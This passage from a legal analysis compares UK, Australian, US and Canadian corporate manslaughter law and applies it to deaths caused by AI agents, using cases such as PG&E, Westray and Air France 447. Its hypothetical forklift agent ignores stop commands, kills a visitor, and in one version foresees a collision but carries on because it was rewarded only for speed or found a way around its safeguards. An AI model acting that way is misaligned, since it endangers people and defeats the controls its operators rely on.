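Because the 2007 Act refers to how a company's activities are "managed or organised", jurors no longer have to identify a guilty director. They consider how the whole job was arranged, and they can combine what several people did or failed to do. In the warehouse, that would include who let the agent control the forklifts, what tests they ran first, and why visitors were walking where the forklifts drove. The firm could not defend itself by saying that the agent made the fatal decision, because leaving such decisions to an agent was part of how the firm organised its work. Automating a senior post might have made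 a company harder to convict under the old law, but under the 2007 Act the choice to automate is itself evidence.

A breach is gross if the conduct falls "far below what can reasonably be expected of the organisation in the circumstances". This test is less circular than the one in *Adomako* because the Act gives jurors specific factors to consider. They must consider whether the organisation broke health and safety law and, if so, how seriously and how great a risk of death that created. They may also consider guidance from the safety regulator and any attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices that encouraged or tolerated the failure. A developer's own release policy is not official guidance, but jurors can consider anything relevant, and a company would find it hard to explain why it broke its own rules.

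This legal test may also avoid the problem that *Rose* creates for prosecutions of individuals, where only what the defendant actually knew about the danger counts. If an organisation never did the testing that would have exposed a lethal fault, a jury could treat that failure as the gross breach. This is only a reasonable guess, because no court appears to have ruled on whether *Rose* limits the Act.

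The bad management must have caused the death, though it need not be the only cause. This could be hard to prove if nobody can explain why the agent steered into the driver. Prosecutors could probably avoid the problem by relying on a missing precaution that would have prevented the death whatever the explanation, such as a barrier between people and forklifts.

The penalty is an unlimited fine. Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026), a law firm's review of recent cases, gives an expected range of £300,000 to £7.5 million, with more for a "very large organisation". The court can also order the organisation to publicise its conviction and, if prosecutors ask, to correct the breach and related weaknesses in its systems. For the warehouse firm, that might mean fitting an emergency stop that the agent cannot override. Nobody can go to prison under the Act or be guilty of aiding the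 offence, so prosecutors must charge any manager separately with manslaughter or a safety offence. In England and Wales, a corporate manslaughter prosecution needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, so a bereaved family cannot start one without it.

### The first conviction

Alexander Wright, a 27-year-old geologist, worked for Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, which had eight employees and tested soil for builders. In September 2008 he was taking samples in an unsupported pit about 3.5 metres deep on a building plot near Stroud. The managing director, Peter Eaton, had left for the day, and Wright was still in the pit when it collapsed and killed him.

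Most of the elements were easy to prove. Cotswold was Wright's employer, so it owed him a duty of care. It routinely used unsupported pits, so the fault lay in how it organised its activities. Industry guidance warned against entering unsupported pits deeper than 1.2 metres, which was strong evidence of a gross breach. Eaton ran the company, so senior management's role was hard to dispute.

The jury convicted Cotswold in February 2011 and the judge fined it £385,000, more than a year's turnover, to be paid over ten years. The Court of Appeal refused to reduce the fine even though it might put the company out of business. Prosecutors had charged Eaton personally with manslaughter, but he was too ill to stand trial.

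The case showed that the Act worked, but it was a weak test. Eaton was clearly the directing mind of an eight-person company, so prosecutors could probably have convicted the company under the old law too, if they could have proved his guilt in his absence.

### At least 34 convictions, mostly of small firms

Lists and reports of individual cases add up to at least 34 convictions by August 2026, about two a year since the Act came into force. The true number is probably somewhat higher because the lists are incomplete after 2017. Most of the convicted firms were small or medium-sized, and most of the deaths involved ordinary industrial dangers such as fragile roofs, collapsing walls and unguarded machinery. Fines have ranged from £8,000, for a street-sweeping company, to £2 million.

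One conviction, that of Deco-Pak in January 2022, came after a robotic packing arm crushed a worker, Andrew Tibbott, to death. The robot's involvement does not seem to have caused any special legal difficulty. An industrial arm is far more predictable than an AI agent, but the legal issue would be much the same, namely how the company had arranged for people to work near a machine that could kill them.

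Kingsley Napley describes three recent cases. Fairytales Day Nursery pleaded guilty over the death in 2022 of a 14-month-old child in its care, and one of its staff received three years and four months in prison for gross negligence manslaughter. UK Athletics, the national governing body for athletics, pleaded guilty over the death in 2017 of Abdullah Hayayei, a Paralympian from the United Arab Emirates. In 2026 a judge fined Cotswold Rainwater Services, apparently unrelated to Cotswold Geotechnical, £450,000 after an electric shock killed a guttering engineer in 2024.

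Greenfeeds was fined £2 million in 2022 after two workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed. The judge found that the company had "simply ignored" repeated warnings. A senior manager was also sentenced to 13 years in prison for two counts of gross negligence manslaughter. So a company can be convicted under the 2007 Act either alongside an individual or instead of one.

### Does the old problem return for large companies?

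Critics of the Act have long objected that the senior management requirement would let large companies escape again. A big company can leave safety to its site managers, and prosecutors must then show that people much higher up played a substantial part in what went wrong. The convictions fit this prediction, since no company on the scale of P&O, Railtrack or Balfour Beatty is among them.

The record could have other explanations. Small firms do a lot of the most dangerous work, especially in construction. The 1974 Act also gives prosecutors a charge that is easier to prove, and a large company may be willing to plead guilty to it if prosecutors drop the manslaughter charge. The best-known prosecution of a large organisation, Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust, collapsed in January 2016 largely because the evidence of gross negligence was weak, so it offers little evidence about the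 senior management element.

Applying the Act to the older disasters tests the criticism better. The Herald's managers on shore had treated a request for warning lights as a joke, and a jury could now consider that together with the captain's orders and the crew's confusion over who closed the doors. After the Southall crash, the judge who sentenced Great Western blamed "a serious fault of senior management", close to the wording Parliament later chose. Both companies could at least have faced a jury under the 2007 Act.

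The criticism therefore seems about half right. The senior management element gives a large company an argument that a small one rarely has, but it is a much lower barrier than the identification doctrine, since no senior manager has to be guilty of anything. It may also be easier to prove against AI developers than against railways, because a laboratory releases a few major models a year and its top executives usually approve each one. It could be harder to prove against deployers, because a middle manager can subscribe to an agent and connect it to something dangerous without involving senior management. Prosecutors would then have to argue that senior managers were at fault for having no rule about it.

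### Section 250: a manager's crime becomes the company's

Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, an organisation commits any offence that a senior manager commits within the "actual or apparent scope of their authority". The section came into force on 29 June 2026 and applies to companies and partnerships, including foreign ones. It replaced a 2023 provision that covered only listed economic crimes.

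A failed prosecution of Barclays did a lot to bring about these reforms. As Red Lion Chambers' *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2026) recounts, the High Court held in 2018 that even the bank's chief executive and finance director were not its directing mind for a disputed deal with Qatari investors, because they did not have full authority over it. On that reasoning, hardly anyone at a large company would qualify as its directing mind.

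A senior manager is an individual who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of an organisation's activities, or in deciding how they are run. According to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025), this definition comes from the 2007 Act and depends on what people do rather than their job titles. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) suggests that it could include regional managers, heads of divisions and senior project managers. Mr Clement, who ran one Tesco shop out of many, would probably still not qualify, but the regional director above him might. Clifford Chance's *Further changes to corporate criminal liability in the UK* (2026) gives a junior employee who supplies investigators with technical facts as an example of someone who would not be a senior manager.

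At a large AI developer, the people who run safety testing or the division that sells agents could well be senior managers. Most engineers would not be, however much they knew about the model. The agent could not be one, even if it managed much of the business, because only an "individual" qualifies.

The authority requirement can be met even if the company did not authorise the crime. Travers Smith's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains, citing the official notes, that the act only has to be of a type that the manager was authorised to do, or that someone in that position would ordinarily do. An executive with power to approve releases would therefore be acting within their authority if they recklessly approved a lethal one. The outer limit is unclear. Red Lion Chambers mentions a concern raised with Parliament that a company might be guilty of dangerous driving if a senior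 manager drove badly between meetings. The Law Commission had suggested leaving out the authority requirement.

Companies have complained most that section 250 lacks a safeguards defence like the one for failure-to-prevent offences. Those offences make a company answer for junior staff and outside agents whom it may barely control, so it seems fair to acquit a company that properly tried to control them. Section 250 instead treats a senior manager's crime as the company's own, so the company cannot defend itself by saying it took reasonable steps to prevent someone else's crime.

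That logic works less well when the manager has acted against the company. Slaughter and May points out that a company could in principle be guilty of a fraud against itself, because section 250, unlike the American rule, does not require that the manager intended to benefit the company. If the company had good procedures, prosecutors might still decide that a trial was not in the public interest, or a judge might impose a smaller fine.

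Nobody knows yet how courts will apply these tests. On 22 May 2026 Slaughter and May reported that prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 provision in almost two and a half years. Red Lion Chambers, writing after section 250 took effect, still knew of none. It also reported doubts that safety regulators would make much use of section 250, since they have their own offences. Deferred prosecution agreements, which suspend a charge while a company pays and reforms, remain largely limited to economic crimes, so after a death prosecutors would have to take the company to trial or drop the case.

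### Can section 250 be used for manslaughter?

Several law firms, including Kingsley Napley, have told their clients that a company could now be guilty of gross negligence manslaughter if one of its senior managers was. Travers Smith thinks this would let prosecutors avoid using the 2007 Act, because they would not have to show that the company's management arrangements were grossly deficient. Neither firm mentions section 20 of the 2007 Act, under which gross negligence manslaughter is "abolished in its application to corporations".

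*Corporate Criminal Liability under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, published by the barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row when the 2026 Act was still a bill, gives an example of how the new rule could reach further than the 2007 Act. A careful ferry company has a senior manager whose job is to close the bow doors. One day he is drunk, presses the wrong button and falls asleep, and the ship capsizes. He may be guilty of manslaughter, but the 2007 Act would not apply to the company because his mistake did not result from how senior management ran it. Under section 250 of the 2026 Act, the company would apparently be guilty with him. 25 Bedford Row thought the bill needed amending for consistency with the 2007 Act, but Slaughter and May notes that Parliament passed this part unchanged.

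The plain words of section 250 support the law firms' reading. A manager who kills by gross negligence commits "an offence", and the organisation "also commits the offence". Where two Acts conflict, the later one normally prevails. Section 250 does exempt an organisation that would not commit the offence if it did what the manager did, but only where all the conduct happened abroad, which could suggest that Parliament wanted no such exception for conduct in Britain. Travers Smith also thinks that making manslaughter easier to prosecute was one of the government's main aims.

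The opposing argument is that section 20 abolished the old offence for companies, rather than only changing whose fault counts as the company's, so there may be nothing left for section 250 to attribute. The official notes to the 2007 Act state that corporate manslaughter prosecutions will in future "fall under this legislation", and the CPS's guidance, *Corporate Manslaughter*, also treats the old offence as abolished for companies. Courts are reluctant to find that Parliament has repealed a law without mentioning it, particularly when a general provision appears to override a specific one. Section 250 expressly repeals its 2023 forerunner but does not mention the 2007 Act. The law firms' reading would also let prosecutors avoid the senior management element and the Director of Public Prosecutions' consent, both of which Parliament required for corporate manslaughter.

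The argument from section 20 looks stronger, at least for England, because section 250 can apply to thousands of other offences without reviving one that Parliament abolished for companies. But no court appears to have decided the point, and the bill's explanatory notes confirm only that the identification doctrine survives alongside the new rule. A judge who read "an offence" literally could easily decide the other way.

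According to the notes to the 2007 Act, section 20 does not affect culpable homicide, the Scottish counterpart of manslaughter, so the law firms' reading is stronger in Scotland. Section 20 also covers only manslaughter by gross negligence, so it would not protect a company whose senior manager used an agent to murder someone. However, murder carries a mandatory life sentence, which a company cannot serve.

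The disagreement matters mainly when a senior manager makes a personal blunder inside a well-run company, such as mistyping an instruction to an agent and then ignoring the alarms. Prosecutors would need section 250 to pursue the company in such a case. If a senior manager was grossly negligent in how they ran the business, prosecutors can probably use the 2007 Act against the company instead.

### Australia: culture as evidence of guilt

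Australia's federal Criminal Code goes further than either British law by letting a prosecutor use a company's culture to prove its state of mind. The prosecutor can prove intention, knowledge or recklessness by showing that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. "Culture" includes attitudes, policies and practices in the whole company or in the relevant part of it. For crimes of negligence, a court can add together the conduct of any number of employees, even if none of them was negligent alone. The main limitation is that these rules apply to federal crimes, while most Australian homicide law is state law. Prosecutors have rarely relied on the rules.

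By the end of 2024, all of Australia's states and territories had instead passed industrial manslaughter laws. Under Queensland's 2017 law, a business commits the offence if its negligence causes a death at work. The state's first conviction came in 2020, after a reversing forklift killed a worker at Brisbane Auto Recycling. The court fined the company A$3 million and gave its two directors suspended sentences for reckless conduct. Queensland can also imprison a senior officer for up to 20 years for industrial manslaughter, whereas the British Act punishes only organisations.

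### Three versions of the warehouse death

Which law investigators used would affect the evidence they wanted from a company that runs AI agents. Suppose the forklift agent had ignored stop commands on three earlier nights. The night shift knew about the incidents, the software team knew that an update had changed the agent's behaviour, and the board had abolished the job of the person who compared such reports. No individual was grossly negligent, so section 250 would not help. Under the 2007 Act, investigators would want the incident logs, the risk assessment and the board papers on abolishing the job to show that senior management had left the firm unable to notice that its agent had become dangerous.

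Now suppose the reports did reach the operations director, who kept the agent running to clear a backlog. Investigators would focus on what she personally knew about the risk to life, how much of the business she ran and whether she had authority over the agent. They would need all of this evidence for a case under section 250, if a court allowed one, and could also use much of it under the 2007 Act, because her decision was part of how senior management ran the work.

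In a third version, the firm has excellent written rules, but supervisors mute the agent's proximity alarms on every shift because delivery targets leave no time to stop. Evidence about who set the targets, and what happened to workers who stopped anyway, could help prove a federal offence in Australia even if no executive mentioned the alarms. A British jury could treat the muting as a sign of gross breach under the 2007 Act, but prosecutors would still have to connect it to senior management, most likely through the people who set the targets.

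## Pacific Gas and Electric and the Westray mine: adding up what many people knew

American federal law starts from respondeat superior, which is much more favourable to prosecutors than the English identification doctrine because the guilty employee can be of any rank, even a shop manager like Tesco's Mr Clement. But the rule still requires one guilty employee, and in a large organisation the knowledge that would make someone guilty is often spread among people who don't share it with each other. Some American courts have therefore let juries add together what different employees knew, which English judges refused to do after the Herald of Free Enterprise sank. Canada now allows something similar by statute for crimes of negligence.

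### A secret discount on sugar

The American rule goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central R. R. v. United States* (1909). In 1904 the railroad's published price for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was usually 23 cents per 100 pounds. Its traffic managers agreed to refund 5 cents of that so that the customer would not send the sugar by boat. A 1903 federal law banned such rebates and treated what a railroad's agents did within the scope of their employment as the railroad's own acts. A jury convicted the company and its assistant traffic manager, Fred Pomeroy. The trial court fined Pomeroy $6,000 and the company $108,000.

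The railroad argued that the fine punished innocent shareholders, who had never authorised a crime. The Supreme Court replied that civil courts already made companies pay for wrongs their agents committed in the course of their work, and that criminal liability went "only a step farther". It reasoned that a company that profits from a deal, and can only act through people, should answer for what those people know and intend. The judges also had a practical reason, since the government had been unable to stop rebates while it could punish only individuals.

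The Court was applying a statute that expressly made the railroad liable for its agents' acts, and it accepted that companies cannot commit some crimes. Federal courts have since applied the rule much more widely. But homicide is mostly a matter for the states, and many of them have a stricter test for corporate guilt. Under the Model Penal Code, a company is guilty of most serious crimes only if its board or a "high managerial agent" committed, authorised or recklessly tolerated them.

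### What the Bank of New England knew

Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough went to the same branch of the Bank of New England 31 times. On every visit he handed a teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, but the bank reported none of McDonough's until it received a grand jury subpoena. Failing to report was a crime only if it was wilful, so prosecutors had to prove that the bank knew about its duty and meant to disregard it.

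In *United States v. Bank of New England*, the trial judge told jurors that the bank knew the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that this would allow a conviction for "negligently maintaining a poor communications network". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit rejected the objection in 1987. It reasoned that large companies divide tasks, and the knowledge needed for them, into small parts, and it called the instruction necessary for a bank organised in this way.

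The trial judge told jurors they could find the bank wilful if one employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. To assess indifference, they were to consider whether the bank had responded to warnings, told its staff about the law and checked that they obeyed it. The judge did not tell jurors to add up the employees' intentions.

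Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), lawyers at a firm that defends companies, argue in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* that collective knowledge did not really decide the case. They point to evidence that a head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report him because he was "a good customer". That would be enough to convict the bank under ordinary respondeat superior, at least for one withdrawal. But it does not easily explain 31 convictions, especially as the jury acquitted Murphy of helping the bank commit the offences. The appeal judges also relied on the staff's failure to ask questions about McDonough, whom they suspected of being a bookmaker. The judges thought a jury could treat that failure as flagrant indifference.

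Later courts have mostly kept the doctrine narrow. As Nyquist and colleagues report, a federal court in Pennsylvania accepted in 1990 that a company has the collective knowledge of its employees but held that "specific intent cannot be aggregated similarly". In a 2010 civil fraud case, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to let a claimant prove a company's guilty state of mind by combining pieces of innocent knowledge. Massachusetts courts allow prosecutors to use collective knowledge to prove that a company knew something, but not that it was reckless. That limit could matter a great deal after a death, because reckless killing is a standard form of manslaughter in the United States.

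Federal prosecutors have also become less keen on holding companies liable for knowledge scattered among their staff. In December 2025, senior officials at the Department of Justice said that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they can also charge an individual whose conduct can be attributed to it. Another administration could reverse this policy, and it does not bind the state prosecutors who bring most homicide cases.

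### San Bruno: a crime of not putting the data together

On 9 September 2010 a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, a city just south of San Francisco. The explosion killed eight people, injured 58 and destroyed 38 homes. Federal accident investigators traced the rupture to a badly welded seam in a section of pipe installed in 1956. PG&E's records wrongly listed that section as seamless.

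Federal prosecutors charged PG&E with knowingly and wilfully breaking pipeline safety regulations, but charged no one with homicide. The original indictment, which the U.S. Attorney's Office (2014) filed in April 2014, included a charge of failing to "gather and integrate" data about threats to a pipeline. That charge suited a case about scattered knowledge well, because a company can normally reply that its departments had no reason to pool what they knew, but PG&E had a legal duty to do so.

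The evidence included emails in which staff complained about the company's pipeline database. In March 2009 an engineer wrote that it contained "a ton of errors" for three lines, including the one that later exploded, according to Courthouse News' *PG&E Knew Pipeline Data Was Flawed, Feds Say*. Prosecutors also charged PG&E with obstructing the accident investigation. It had given investigators a policy for ranking the dangers of old pipes, then tried to withdraw it as an unapproved draft, although it had followed the policy since 2009.

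Before the trial, PG&E asked Judge Thelton Henderson to dismiss the indictment. A prosecutor had told the grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, that the company could be guilty through the actions of all its employees, even if no single employee was. Henderson refused in December 2015. According to Nyquist and colleagues, he did not think the prosecution was trying to establish guilt by combining innocent pieces of knowledge, and he relied on older cases about transport companies that had ignored known safety duties. In one, a trucking company's employees collectively knew that it was breaking a rule about unfit drivers, and the company did nothing. Henderson also applied a lenient test, under which a court dismisses an indictment only if a mistake before the grand jury harmed the defendant.

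Lawyers have disagreed about what the judge told the trial jury. Solow, a former head of the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, described the result in *What Does A Corporation Have to “Know” To Be Criminally Prosecuted?* as the first contested case in decades in which a company was convicted of a wilful crime on a theory of collective intent. The title of Business Crimes Bulletin's *Utility Company Convicted for Regulatory Violations Based on Corporate Collective Knowledge* (2016) gives much the same impression. But Nyquist and colleagues cite the court's written instruction on wilfulness, which allowed jurors to find that PG&E had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had. Their account is probably the better one. If so, prosecutors could use collective knowledge to prove what PG&E knew, but to convict it they still had to show that a particular employee had acted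 wilfully.

In August 2016 the jury convicted PG&E of five of the 11 pipeline charges and of obstruction. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *PG&E Found Guilty Of Obstruction Of An Agency Proceeding*, Brian Stretch, the chief federal prosecutor in San Francisco, blamed "the choices and priorities set at the top". But Insurance Journal (2016) reported that prosecutors had charged no employees. If the jury followed the instruction, it must have found that at least one employee broke the law on purpose.

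PG&E originally faced a fine of up to $1.13 billion. Judge Henderson halved that before the trial, and while the jury was deliberating, prosecutors asked him to reduce the maximum to $6 million. They gave no reason, according to ABC30's *Judge cuts potential fine after California pipeline blast*. In January 2017 Henderson imposed $3 million, the most he could for six convictions, and five years of probation. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program* lists the other terms: an outside monitor, up to $3 million of spending on advertisements about the company's crimes, and 10,000 hours of community service, 2,000 of them by "high level" employees. According to a court filing by the U.S. Department of Justice (2017), the monitor's duties included checking that PG&E now gathered and reviewed its pipeline data as the regulations required. An order like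 that could matter more to an AI developer than the fine.

PG&E's convictions had the same limitation as the English safety convictions after Southall and Hatfield, because they were not for killing anyone. According to NBC Bay Area, Henderson told the jury, "This case is not about the cause of the San Bruno explosion."

### The Camp Fire: 84 counts of manslaughter

PG&E was still on probation when it caused a much worse disaster, which counts against the idea that convictions deter companies. On 8 November 2018, a worn metal hook that was almost a century old broke on one of its transmission towers in northern California. A live cable came loose and sparked the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people.

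This time a county prosecutor charged PG&E with homicide. In June 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter, which in California requires criminal negligence, and one count of unlawfully starting a fire. The plea did not cover one other death, a suicide. PG&E's chief executive, Bill Johnson, who had joined the company after the fire, said "guilty" 84 times as the judge read out the victims' names.

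The court imposed the maximum fine, about $3.5 million, or roughly $40,000 for each death. PG&E separately agreed to a $13.5 billion settlement with victims of this and other fires. The prosecutor charged no executives because he did not think the evidence could prove any individual's guilt. PG&E had bought the line in 1930, and many people had since made decisions about inspecting and maintaining it.

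The Camp Fire case shows that an American court can convict a very large company of manslaughter even when no individual in it is charged. It is weaker evidence that prosecutors can combine the failings of managers who worked there at different times, because PG&E pleaded guilty and no court had to decide that question. An AI company might have good reason to contest it. Its model may contain code and training data chosen by people who left years ago, and a later team may not know why an earlier one accepted a particular risk.

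### Westray and section 22.1

On 9 May 1992 methane and coal dust exploded in the Westray mine in Nova Scotia, killing all 26 men underground. The mine had been in production for less than a year. In *A Predictable Path to Disaster*, the report of the public inquiry, Justice Peter Richard found that managers had let explosive dust build up and put production ahead of safety, and that government inspectors had failed to enforce the law.

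Police charged the mine's owner, Curragh, and two managers with manslaughter and criminal negligence causing death. Nova Scotia had also brought 52 charges under its workplace safety law but dropped them, partly to protect the criminal case. The criminal case failed for reasons that had little to do with whether the company was guilty. The trial judge halted it in 1995 because prosecutors had not disclosed evidence to the defence. Higher courts ordered a new trial, partly because the judge had privately telephoned a senior official to ask for the lead prosecutor's removal. In 1998, when Curragh was already insolvent, prosecutors decided they were unlikely to win and dropped the case.

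The Westray case never got far enough to test whether the identification doctrine worked for large companies, though people often cite it as proof that the doctrine did not. Canadian courts had already made the doctrine looser than England's by accepting that a company could have several directing minds in different regions or departments. Even so, the miners' families and their union campaigned for a new law, and Parliament passed the "Westray bill" in 2003.

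The bill added section 22.1 to the Criminal Code, which applies to crimes of negligence and has two stages:

1. A "representative" of the organisation must have committed the offence while acting within their authority. Alternatively, two or more representatives must have done things that would have amounted to the offence if one of them had done them all.
2. The senior officer responsible for that part of the organisation's activities must have departed markedly from the standard of care that could reasonably be expected to prevent the offence. A court can also judge the senior officers together.

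The Code defines representatives as directors, partners, employees, members, agents and contractors. A senior officer is someone who plays an important role in making policy or manages an important part of the organisation's activities.

In the earlier warehouse example, the night shift knew about the ignored stop commands and the software team knew about the update. Under section 22.1, a court could treat their conduct as that of one person who knew about both problems and left the forklifts running near visitors. That person might well have shown the reckless disregard for life that criminal negligence requires. The court would then consider the senior officer in charge of the warehouse. If she had cut the only job that involved comparing such reports and put nothing in its place, prosecutors would have a strong argument that she fell markedly short of the expected standard of care. They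 would not have to prove that she committed a crime herself.

The best-known conviction under the new rules followed an accident in Toronto on Christmas Eve 2009, when a suspended platform outside a block of flats broke apart with six workers on it. Four of them died, including the site supervisor, who had let all six aboard with only two safety lines. Their employer, Metron Construction, pleaded guilty to criminal negligence causing death. An appeal court raised its fine from C$200,000 to C$750,000 in 2013.

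Metron accepted that the supervisor was a senior officer, so the Canadian definition can include people lower in a company than the British one can. But his conduct alone was enough for both stages of section 22.1, so the court did not need to combine the conduct of several people. Applying the section to an accident with an AI agent would therefore be much harder than it was in this case.

### Can a company be guilty when nobody was?

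Nyquist and colleagues give an example that makes the case against aggregation look strong. One employee certifies to the government that a company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Another employee knows about a conflict but not about the certificate. The company has made a false statement, though neither employee lied. If a court combines the two employees' knowledge and finds that the company lied, it has invented a dishonest intention that no person had.

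Solow quotes with approval a complaint by PG&E's lawyers that prosecutors wanted to "aggregate the innocent conduct of (unnamed) employees to manufacture a corporate criminal". Solow also argues that prosecutors don't need the doctrine, because someone who deliberately keeps information apart so that nobody will learn the truth is wilfully blind, and the company is guilty through that person.

In a 2003 fraud case, a federal appeals court warned that if liability always required one fully informed employee, companies would set up separate offices whose staff signed certificates and knew nothing else. Even the Washington court that rejected collective knowledge in 2010 accepted that a company might be reckless if its own structure kept it from learning the facts. On this view, the company is at fault for failing to connect what it knew, so a court doesn't have to treat the combined knowledge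 of innocent employees as a guilty mind.

Solow's answer covers companies that separate information on purpose, but not those that do so unintentionally. The warehouse firm's board wanted to save a salary and had no plan to keep anyone ignorant.

The objection seems more convincing for some crimes than for others. Fraud and lying are wrong because of the dishonest intention, so a conviction should require that someone had it. But negligence often consists of failing to put facts together, so a court need only find that a careful company would have noticed the danger. Canadian law also requires that a senior officer departed markedly from the standard of care, which protects companies whose staff failed to share information only through bad luck.

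Hindsight is a more serious worry. After a fatal accident, investigators know which two emails to put side by side, but before it, those emails were among millions of others. A fair prosecution would have to show that the company had no reasonable system for finding such warnings, not just that the warnings existed.

### Logs that nobody read

AI companies hold a lot of information that no person has seen. Automated tests run overnight, agents record thousands of actions an hour, and monitoring software produces more alerts than staff can read. Suppose the forklift agent's log recorded every ignored stop command, but nobody opened the log until after the visitor died.

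Under the instruction in *Bank of New England*, the company probably did not know about the ignored commands, because the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, and here no employee knew about them. Solow cites *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) in support of the same conclusion. The newspaper had published an advertisement containing errors that its own earlier stories would have exposed, and the Supreme Court held that having those stories in its files did not prove that the newspaper knew the advertisement was false. *Sullivan* was a civil case about press freedom, so a criminal court need not follow it, but if every stored file counted as knowledge, almost any large company would count as knowing a great deal that none of its employees knew.

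Perversely, the law may treat a company as knowing less after it replaces its safety analysts with software, even though it records more. If the Hugging Face break-in had killed someone, the outcome of a trial might have depended on whether an OpenAI employee had seen and misjudged each missed warning sign, or whether the sign had existed only in a log.

Prosecutors could get around the problem by arguing that managers deliberately avoided looking, since the judge in *Bank of New England* let jurors infer knowledge from conscious avoidance. An email saying "don't open those reports before the launch" would be strong evidence of this. Prosecutors could also prove what managers knew about the monitoring itself. The PG&E jury convicted a company that knew its records were unreliable, even if nobody knew about the bad weld. Similarly, prosecutors could use a manager's knowledge that hundreds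 of serious alerts went unread each week, even if the manager had read none of them.

Finally, they could choose a crime of negligence, which requires only that a reasonable company would have read the log. This looks like the best route for most deaths involving AI. A company that records safety alerts has more or less admitted that they are worth checking. If it leaves the checking to a second AI that wrongly dismisses the alerts, a jury could ask why managers trusted that AI and whether anyone ever checked its work.

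### Is an AI agent a company's "agent"?

Respondeat superior makes a company liable for its agents, and section 22.1 covers an organisation's agents too, but in these rules "agent" means a person with authority to act for somebody else. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, published in 2006, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A court could depart from that and treat software as an agent, but the company would still not be guilty under respondeat superior unless the software had committed a crime, including any mens rea the crime requires. In *New York Central*, the Supreme Court attributed human "knowledge and purposes" to the railroad.

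Canadian law probably leads to the same result. *When AI Kills*, an analysis by the Canadian technology-law clinic CIPPIC, concludes that a court would treat an AI as a tool and look for fault among the people and organisations behind it. It cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a British Columbia tribunal rejected the airline's claim that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and held Air Canada responsible for everything on its site. *Moffatt* was a small civil dispute. It makes blaming the AI a poor excuse, but it does not establish that a chatbot is an employee or that the airline knows whatever is in the chatbot's data.

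Whether an AI agent counts as a company's representative matters more under section 22.1 of Canada's Criminal Code than it does in the United States. If it did count, a court might combine its conduct with that of human staff and ask whether one person who had done all of it would have been criminally negligent. Prosecutors might then not have to prove that the software had a mind. But every other entry on the Code's list of representatives appears to describe a person or an organisation, so a judge would need a good reason to read "agent" as including software. Scholars who want the law to treat an AI as its company's employee are proposing a change to these rules.

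The word "contractor" may be more useful. If a Canadian warehouse hires a developer to install and run its forklift agent, the developer could be the warehouse's representative. Prosecutors could then combine the developer's failure to pass on a test result with the night shift's failure to report the ignored commands, provided both were acting within their authority. A developer that only sells online access to a general-purpose model looks more like a supplier, so the argument would be harder to make.

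Under the Westray bill, anyone who directs how "another person" does work has a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent injuries. A supervisor who directs only AI agents is not directing another person, so prosecutors would have to find a different duty, such as one owed to visitors or one arising from control of dangerous machinery.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest that courts treat an AI system's behaviour as evidence about the people who made and used it, without treating the system as a person. Courts would examine what the system was built to pursue, what it could predict and what safeguards it had. If the forklift agent's records showed that it had predicted a collision and carried on because its designers rewarded only speed, that would be strong evidence against whoever chose the reward. The records would help much less if the designers had taken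 sensible precautions and the agent had found a way around them, because they might then explain the death in detail without identifying anyone who was at fault.

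## Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX: deaths involving automated flight systems

Aviation provides some of the best evidence on how criminal courts treat automation that misleads or fails its human operator. In May 2026 a French appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary homicide over the crash of Flight 447, whose pilots had stalled an aircraft that could still fly. American prosecutors charged Boeing over two 737 MAX crashes, but only with deceiving its regulator, and later dropped the charge. Neither case involved AI, since the software on all three aircraft followed fixed rules. But a developer whose AI agent hands a problem to an unprepared human would face many of the same legal questions.

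### Four minutes over the Atlantic

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. The Airbus A330 measured its speed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow. A few hours into the flight, the captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes, according to the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. When the computers detected that the speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall.

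A stall occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the remedy is to lower the nose. The co-pilot who was flying raised it, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing everyone on board.

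The probes recovered quickly. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for 29 seconds, and on the right for 61 seconds at most. But the cockpit made the problem hard to diagnose. Although the computers detected that the speeds disagreed, the screen showed the pilots no clear message about it. The stall warning also stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the readings it relied on as invalid. When the co-pilot finally lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

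The BEA listed the crew's mistakes but also criticised the assumptions behind the aircraft's safety planning. Designers and regulators had expected pilots who suddenly lost their speed readings to keep control, work out what had happened and find the right procedure. Neither co-pilot had trained for this at high altitude, and the agency thought they probably never understood that they had lost only their speed readings.

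### Why French law is harder on companies than on individuals

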